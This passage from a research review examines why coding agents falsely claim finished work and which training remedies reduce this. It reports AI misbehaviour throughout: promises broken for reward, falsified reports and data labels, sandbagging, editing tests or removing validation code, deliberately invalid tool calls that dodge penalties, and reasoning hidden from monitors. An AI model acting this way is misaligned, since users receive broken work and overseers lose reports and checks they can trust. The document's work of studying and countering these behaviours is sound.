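|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The belief that finishing is rewarded about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise (0.40/0.60 divided by 0.24/0.76) and made the late checkpoint's odds 68 times as high. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that its work usually has to pass tests, promised not to use the tool, then used it and never told the supervisor. In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The difference between the two beliefs' effects was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

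Longer training made the model's honesty depend more on the reward it expected. Fu summarises this work as showing that longer training erodes honesty, which goes too far. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did (91% against 76%). The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned from any documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, perhaps because it already behaved as if this were so, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty removed most of the broken promises.

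Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward seeking, because attending to the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward. Their results are consistent with this, but they come from comparing early and late points of a single o3 run, not runs with different rewards. Process rewards also involve a grader, so a model trained on them could benefit from attending to it too. The o3 run was also aimed at capabilities in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding passed tests.

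A further experiment links reward seeking to cheating on tests. The researchers compared two models before and after they learned to hack rewards through reinforcement learning. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. So a model that learns to exploit weak tests may also follow graders' preferences more in other situations.

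### Reasoning about the grader

The model's written reasoning from the same o3 run provides further evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) counted how often the model engaged in what they call metagaming, or thinking about matters outside the task, such as how it would be scored or monitored. During the run, the share of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) in which the model recognised that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations.

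Fu cites these figures, but they count only cases where the model suspects that its conduct is being tested. An agent can guess at hidden unit tests without suspecting that. The broader measure of metagaming supports him better, because it rose on both kinds of evaluation, including OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, which also appeared where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. Over the same period, OpenAI's observed rate of successful reward hacking remained very low. A model can evidently think more about its grader without exploiting more loopholes, as Fu's distinction requires.

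One of the evaluations tests for something close to a premature victory declaration. It gives the agent an impossible software task and checks whether the agent submits a pull request that falsely claims to have completed it. In one passage of reasoning, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch how it had got around the requirements. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of runs at the end of capability training and in 58.3% for the released o3, so the safety training in between hardly reduced it. In the task about falsified records, however, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

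Outsiders can look for the same trend in open models. *OLMo-3-32B-Think* and its successor 3.1 share their starting model and training data, and differ only in that 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the extra weeks roughly doubled how often the model remarked that someone might be evaluating it. Earlier in training, imitating example answers had also raised the rate, and training on pairs of better and worse answers had sharply lowered it. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only source of this awareness, and a later training stage can undo some of it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related change during capability training, in which a model came to favour hints about the reward over direct instructions.

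In real use, explicit thoughts about a grader seem to be rare. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports, most of them probably by Claude models. The two samples involve different developers, and the OpenAI figure counts only thoughts that the model wrote down and a monitor flagged. Still, the difference is so large that written thoughts about graders cannot plausibly account for most false reports.

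Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on its models' internal activity during training. In about 5% of sampled training runs, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that keeping track of the grader had helped it earn reward.

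### False reports on the companies' own tests

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, come closest to measuring false completion claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two relevant tests. Two secondary accounts give figures for Anthropic's models: an agency's review of the Claude Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026) and a reader's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card (*Honesty & Hallucinations*).

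| Failure the test looks for | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading final report on a coding task (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate, nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's |
| A final message that hides that the search tool was unavailable (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times Astra's rate, nearly 16 times GPT-6 Sol's |
| A dishonest summary of a coding session with failing tests and missing features (Anthropic) | Fable 5: 4.6%, Opus 4.8: 3.7% | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% |
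| Invented content where the request needs an ability the model lacks (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview: 15.2% | Opus 4.6: 74.0%, Opus 4.5: 64.9% |

OpenAI's coding test counts how often a model falsely claims that it completed an action, verified a result, has access to a tool or is still working in the background. The company chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent it, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI treats such claims as a possible sign that a model puts finishing the task above other concerns. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the composition of the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Because so much changed at once, readers can't tell from the card how much a different reward contributed.

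The OpenAI figures only slightly support Fu's claim about scale. GPT-6 Sol, which is less capable than Astra, appears to make fewer misleading reports. But OpenAI slightly revised the test before measuring GPT-6 Sol, so the ratios of four and eight may not be comparable. The trend across generations goes against his claim, since newer models are generally more capable and make fewer false reports.

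In Anthropic's test of session summaries, the session has already gone wrong, so the score depends on whether the model admits the failure, not on how well it programs. The drop from 65.2% to under 5% is therefore hard to explain by better code alone. However, the score does not cover every kind of false report. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's review of the Opus 4.8 card, lists failures that include a fabricated verification and a false claim to be looking after pull requests. The model also built incomplete solutions on wrong assumptions and lost track of a key testing goal. These are individual cases without rates, so they do not contradict the 3.7%.

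The last row of the table concerns fabricated results. Earlier Claude models often wrote out an invented command and its invented output, as if a shell or database had run it, while Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

An older Anthropic card, for Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the term "agentic laziness" for early stopping. Its definition, as quoted by Fu, covers stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. The term covers more than false reports, because an agent can stop early and say so. It also suggests a lack of effort, but an agent that wrongly believes it has finished would look the same to an observer.

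To test its models on something closer to real work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn for every task, while a language model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor then flagged misconduct and rated its severity. It found misconduct at the two lowest levels, which include overstated success among many other faults, in 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra. Serious cases, such as deleting data without approval, fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra.

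Some of this improvement may be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misconduct. The monitor judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information there. Astra also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for the other model. Among tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but OpenAI doesn't report the same comparison for minor flags.

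Apollo Research had the same difficulty when it tested Astra for the card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A model that is honest because it believes someone is grading its honesty will do well on these tests but may still misreport its work to a user.

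### What Cursor's model learned to avoid

Cursor's account is unusual because it links specific reward rules to specific changes in behaviour. The company trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the model. It then checks the new version for regressions and can release it about five hours after the cycle began.

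One reason for using real sessions is that a simulated environment never quite matches them. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. Jain's audit found a related weakness in Composer 2.5, whose score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 20.7 points when he blocked access to known fixes, the largest drop in the study.

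Training on real use also created loopholes. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the training procedure could produce it even if the model planned nothing. Updates make ordinary failures less likely but ignore discarded attempts, so invalid calls become relatively more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. DeepSWE's rule of leaving out runs that hit a limit could have a similar side effect.

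Composer also learned a second loophole, which was to hand the task back to the user with a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking earns more even when the request is clear. The rule from the earlier analysis of claiming success therefore also applies to whether the agent attempts the work at all. Cursor saw the rate of edits falling steeply and changed the reward to stabilise it.

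When a reward penalizes failed work but not holding back, an agent can learn to stop before trying. This is nearly the opposite of a false "Done", though the user still doesn't get the work. The two cases are among the most direct observations of a reward changing when an agent stops. However, both are short accounts by the company that sells the model, and neither includes a controlled comparison of the old and new rewards.

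Cursor reports that, in controlled tests with users, training on real use increased the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Neither figure measures whether Composer's reports were true. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so a user who believes a false report and discovers the broken build the next day may complain too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will be judging a complete result.

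## Remedies that have been tried

Rewarding a model for honest reports makes it admit more of the failures it knows about. Judging its code by more than tests improves the code somewhat, though models learn to exploit the weaker judges. Some developers no longer let the agent decide when it is done. This is the most direct remedy for stopping too early, but the evidence for it comes mostly from engineers' accounts.

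### A separate reward for honesty

An agent that has cheated on the tests has no reason to admit it if doing so could lose it the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that removes this risk. After the model gives its ordinary answer, it receives a further message requesting a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the stated and implied goals that its answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only how complete and accurate the confession is, and training applies that score only to the confession's text.

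Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 by gaming the tests. One trainer might give a single reward for the whole run and cancel it after learning of the trick, while another might reward the work and the agent's confession separately.

| What the agent does | Single reward | Work + confession |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the trick, and the judge misses it | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Hides the trick, and the judge notices it | 0 | 1 + 0 |
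| Admits the trick | 0 | 1 + 1 |

Under a single reward, an agent never does worse by hiding the trick than by admitting it, and sometimes does better. Separate rewards reverse this, so the agent has no incentive to hide it.

In the earlier four-run example, a large reward for honesty reinforced a failed repair. The separation also prevents this, because the honesty score applies only to the confession.

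A model might still learn to fool the confession judge. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually easier. In their example, honest work on a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission only has to show how the trick worked, and it earns more reward on average than a denial if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

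OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations. The result is encouraging, but a missing requirement in a large program may be harder to confirm than a word count, which anyone can check once the model has pointed to the sentence.

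On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of its answers. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, not just those with violations. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often linked the misbehaviour to a failed goal, instead of saying it was unsure. An exception was a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), where the model often admitted to wrong answers but did not say that it gave them to avoid a score that would block its release.

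For coding agents, the main limitation is that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Many of the false reports in the logs of real sessions may have the same cause. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch could not have confessed to an error it hadn't noticed. The required list of goals might help a little, for example by prompting the agent in the postcode case to write that it had not run the build. Also, checking a confession that mentions only one trivial fault is about as hard as checking the work itself.

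Confessions do not change the ordinary completion report. OpenAI found that models sometimes confessed to behaviour they had hidden in the main answer, so a user benefits only if somebody reads the confession or a program acts on it. The method requires a second output and a second grader, but it does not need labels showing which answers broke the rules. Barak and colleagues therefore hope to add it to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, not just special honesty exercises.

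### Tasks where admitting failure is the right answer

One remedy is to give a model tasks that it cannot complete and reward it for admitting this in its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the company's reasoning model this way. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have, or were too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or removed information from the request.

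| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

Coding showed the smallest improvement, although deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. These tests closely resemble the training tasks. In a sample representing real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole decrease. Such rates also depend on how deception is defined. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition for an impossible coding task after the card came out.

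Rewarding an agent for correctly declaring a task impossible can lead it to give up on tasks it could have done. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a task is possible, and that it would solve a possible task 40% of the time. A solution or a correct declaration that the task is impossible earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Attempting the task without ever declaring it impossible earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 on average, while giving up at once earns 0.30. An agent that tries first and declares the task impossible only if the attempt fails earns 0.58. The risk of giving up too early is therefore greatest when the agent can't tell whether its attempt worked, or when long runs are penalized. The risk also depends on the share of impossible tasks in training, which affects how readily the agent suspects that a task is impossible. Cursor's Composer learned a similar habit of asking questions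 to avoid risky edits.

### Rewarding an accurate level of confidence

With the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, derived earlier, a model can give an answer between "done" and "failed". Their model answered 62.1% of the main set of questions correctly, slightly below the 63.0% after ordinary training. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 21 percentage points. That is less than half the gap after ordinary training, but still large enough to make the model unreliable.

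The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions and one from another third, so the model had to learn when it lacked information. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were correct did almost as well, with gaps of 0.07 on the original kind of question and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. However, this approach requires running two large models.

These experiments tested models on questions and mathematics, not as coding agents. *EET* (2026) tested confidence ratings on code, without training the models to give them. A language model rated each patch from 0 to 100, and the system used the ratings to end runs early. Patches rated above 90 passed 63.6% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model, while those rated below 40 passed 8.7% to 13.8% of the time. *EET* calls the scores reasonably well calibrated, but where patches rated above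 90 passed only 63.6% of the time, the model was overconfident by at least 26 points. The ratings can help a reviewer decide which patches to check first, but they can't be read as probabilities of passing.

If the reward compares an agent's confidence with the results of hidden tests, the agent will learn to predict those results. In the postcode example, it could correctly state 90% confidence that its patch would pass and still leave the user with a broken build. The agent would also have to report which checks it had skipped.

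### A judge that uses the web page

All-or-nothing tests are a poor measure of whether a web page looks right or responds properly. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team first tried judging pages from their source code and screenshots, using a checklist with an average of 26 items. These judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. (A figure below 50% suggests that a tie was also a possible verdict.) The head-to-head result matters more for a reward because training compares individual attempts.

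Models soon learned to exploit judges that looked only at code or fixed images by writing longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page. A planning model reads the request and the page's structure and writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries these out in a live browser and records what happens. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

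Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks than those trained with the earlier judges, and their code did not keep getting longer. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples for a Qwen model, whose score on a human-rated test of web pages rose from 78 to 84. Some of that gain may have come from training on more examples and not from the judge, because 78 was the model's score before the extra training.

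With this reward, "done" means that the page works when somebody uses it. A browser test that scrolled the page would have exposed the false claim in the earlier case, where a list was supposed to load more entries on scrolling. The planner chooses every action before it sees how the page responds. The judge therefore uses less compute and is more stable than an agent that decides each click as it goes, but a page can pass if it fails only after an action the planner didn't foresee.

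### The user's next message

Users can judge requirements that nobody wrote into a test. The Qwen team collected 125,528 work sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative towards the assistant's previous work. It had to quote the words that supported each label and mark unclear replies as neutral. It also recorded whether the criticism was fair. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

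The team used a method called Span-KTO to train the assistant directly on the recorded sessions. It made the assistant's text more likely where users had approved and less likely where they had objected, relative to a frozen copy of the model. It treated the neutral parts as ordinary examples to imitate. The team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, because a stronger agent could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

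On Aone-bench, a private set of software tasks, the resulting model scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model that imitated the whole sessions without using the labels. This 13.3-point difference shows the value of the feedback labels, but it doesn't compare them with a test-pass reward. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%.

Rejected work still contained useful examples. A simpler method only changed how strongly the model imitated each part of the work. With this method, discarding the rejected parts lowered the average score on three SWE-bench sets from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%.

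Feedback also seems to have improved how the assistant behaved when it failed. On unsolved tasks, a judge agent rated Span-KTO's communication 26.5% higher than the imitation model's, and its avoidance of wasted effort 34.5% higher. On solved tasks, no rating improved by more than 6.8%. The team interprets this as fewer pointless retries and clearer explanations of problems. The ratings came from a model and did not measure how many claims were false.

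Here, "done" means that the user accepts the work and moves on. A user who hasn't noticed a broken build may do the same. The label would then be neutral or even positive, and training would reinforce the agent's false report that the work was done. Cursor's training on real use has the same problem when users complain late.

### An agent that inspects the finished code

For whole software projects, the Qwen team used a second agent as the evaluator. It breaks the specification into a checklist, examines the finished code, and gives a pass rate and an overall score. To check the evaluator, the team compared its scores with the results of each project's original tests.

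The evaluator made many of the same mistakes as coding agents. It often read the code without running it or wrote only a few easy tests. It checked individual functions and missed that the whole program failed on startup. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, relied on the project's own tests, or argued that a failing test didn't matter.

Better instructions corrected some of this. With them, the evaluator picked the best of up to four versions of a project 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. When the team added more rules, the rate fell to 59.6%. Even the most accurate evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best version only 70.4% of the time.

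The team then used an evaluator to choose training examples for a smaller Qwen model. The model scored 23.5 after training on the 9,139 chosen examples and 21.6 after training on the same number of random ones. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so doubling the data helped slightly more than choosing it. The evaluator selected examples but did not provide a reward during reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would learn to fool it. This method's definition of "done" is the closest to the full specification, but it depends on an evaluator that may also finish too soon.

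*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward mostly for completing the task, with smaller amounts for good working habits and for passing some of the tests. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped every training run at a fixed turn and had a judge score the unfinished work, using criteria derived from earlier test results, such as whether the agent had checked its edit. The trained model solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on complete runs, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The judge and the tests agreed on only about 60% to 65% of comparisons between runs. Because every training run stops at a fixed turn, no reward depends on the decision to submit, and the agent gets no direct training in when to stop.

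### Taking the decision away from the agent

A completion gate is a check that an agent must pass before it can finish. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes one in Claude Code. The user enters a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model checks whether the work meets it. If not, the agent starts another turn. The process ends when the checker finds that the condition has been met or is impossible to meet, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes a guide to the feature that also mentions a limit on the number of turns.

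According to daily.dev, the checker reads only the conversation, so the wording of the condition matters. If the condition were "empty postcodes work", the checker would have little evidence besides the agent's own claim. The agent would have to run the build and show the output to meet the condition "the build finishes without errors and all tests pass". Anthropic's Stop hook is more reliable because it can run a script when the agent tries to finish. In the postcode case, the script could run the build itself and send the compiler's error back to the agent.

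A gate can still check the wrong version. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the exact version of the code, the checker and the environment, which would have exposed the "healthy" deployment that was still running old code. She also recommends that an agent's report only mark work as ready for checking, and that someone or something else gather the evidence needed to mark it complete. A rejection must also block the next step, because a warning alone doesn't prevent a merge.

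On long projects, a list of required features can be used to decide when the work is done. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises the problem Anthropic's engineers wanted to solve. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, and later sessions saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* explains that Anthropic had the first session write a list of required features, each with test steps and marked as not passing. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features. Later sessions could see what remained, but agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. The list therefore helps more with forgotten work than with careless checking.

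Anthropic later divided long projects among three agents, one to plan, one to write the code and one to evaluate it. Agents had been overconfident when they graded their own work, according to ericfode's *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*. The three agents produced complete applications over several hours, though BestHub's *How Anthropic Advances Agent Development* reports that a music program built this way was still far from a professional tool. BestHub adds that such set-ups are worthwhile only for tasks near the limit of a model's abilities, and otherwise just add cost and delay.

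Some early stops need a different remedy. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle. To address this, the engineers restarted the agent with a fresh context. They now cite this as a fix that can become outdated as models improve.

### Whether a gate becomes the next target

Agents may learn to pass a stricter check without doing the work, and there is good evidence that they do when passing the check earns the training reward. LinkedIn's agent learned to remove validation code once a successful build earned the reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before its developers added defences.

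A required check can also be too easy to pass. The agent that repaired C and C++ programs could not finish until its code compiled, yet many of its patches compiled but were not correct repairs.

Gates can still be useful. Suppose an agent stops 100 times, and 30 of those times the work is faulty. A gate catches 18 of the 30, and the agent repairs nine of those. It either reports the other nine as unfinished or finds a trick that gets them through the gate.

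| Result | No gate | Gate, unrepaired work reported | Gate, unrepaired work disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software accepted | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Faulty software accepted | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Reported as unfinished | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Even if the agent disguises every fault it can't repair, the user gets more working software than without the gate. If it disguises all 18 faults and repairs none, that benefit disappears, and the user may be worse off because the gate makes the false report more convincing.

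Real gates could easily catch some faults, because agents in *Multi-step SWE* often stopped after identifying a failing check themselves. A gate that only reran the tests an agent had already run would catch far fewer, because patches that pass those tests often fail the hidden ones.

Several precautions make a gate harder to cheat. *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and reverses any changes the agent made to test files. It also builds the project in isolation and reports a failed setup separately, so that the agent does not get zero reward for a fault in its environment. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises commands that only print fixed text, because they could put "all tests passed" into a conversation that a checker reads. It also penalises repeated commands and other idle steps, but gives no bonuses, since bonuses could encourage cheating. Trainers can also penalise known tricks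 directly, as the Qwen team did with its monitor.

The agent also needs a way to end the run honestly without passing the gate, such as the reporting tool in Matter's experiments. Otherwise, an agent that would have stopped too early can end up running endlessly. The gate may also push an agent to do more than the user wanted, a tendency OpenAI already found to be stronger in GPT-5.6 than in GPT-5.5.

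| Remedy | Acts on the stop | Acts on the state of the work | Acts on the report | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately rewarded confession | No | No | Adds a second report | Trivial confessions, and silence about unnoticed faults |
| Reward for admitting that a task is impossible | Yes | No | Yes | Giving up on possible tasks |
| Reward for accurate confidence | Only if a program uses the score to end runs | No | Yes | Confidence about the tests and not the request |
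| Live-browser judge | No | Yes | No | Pages that work only for predictable actions |
| Training on user feedback | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Imitating false reports that users missed |
| Agent that inspects the code | No | Yes | No | Plausible code that the evaluator never runs |
| Goal condition checked by another model | Yes | Indirectly | No | Output written to convince the checker |
| Fresh build and tests run by a script | Yes | Yes, where the checks apply | No | Weakened checks or endless runs |
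| Feature list that the agent must clear | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Features marked as complete without a full check |
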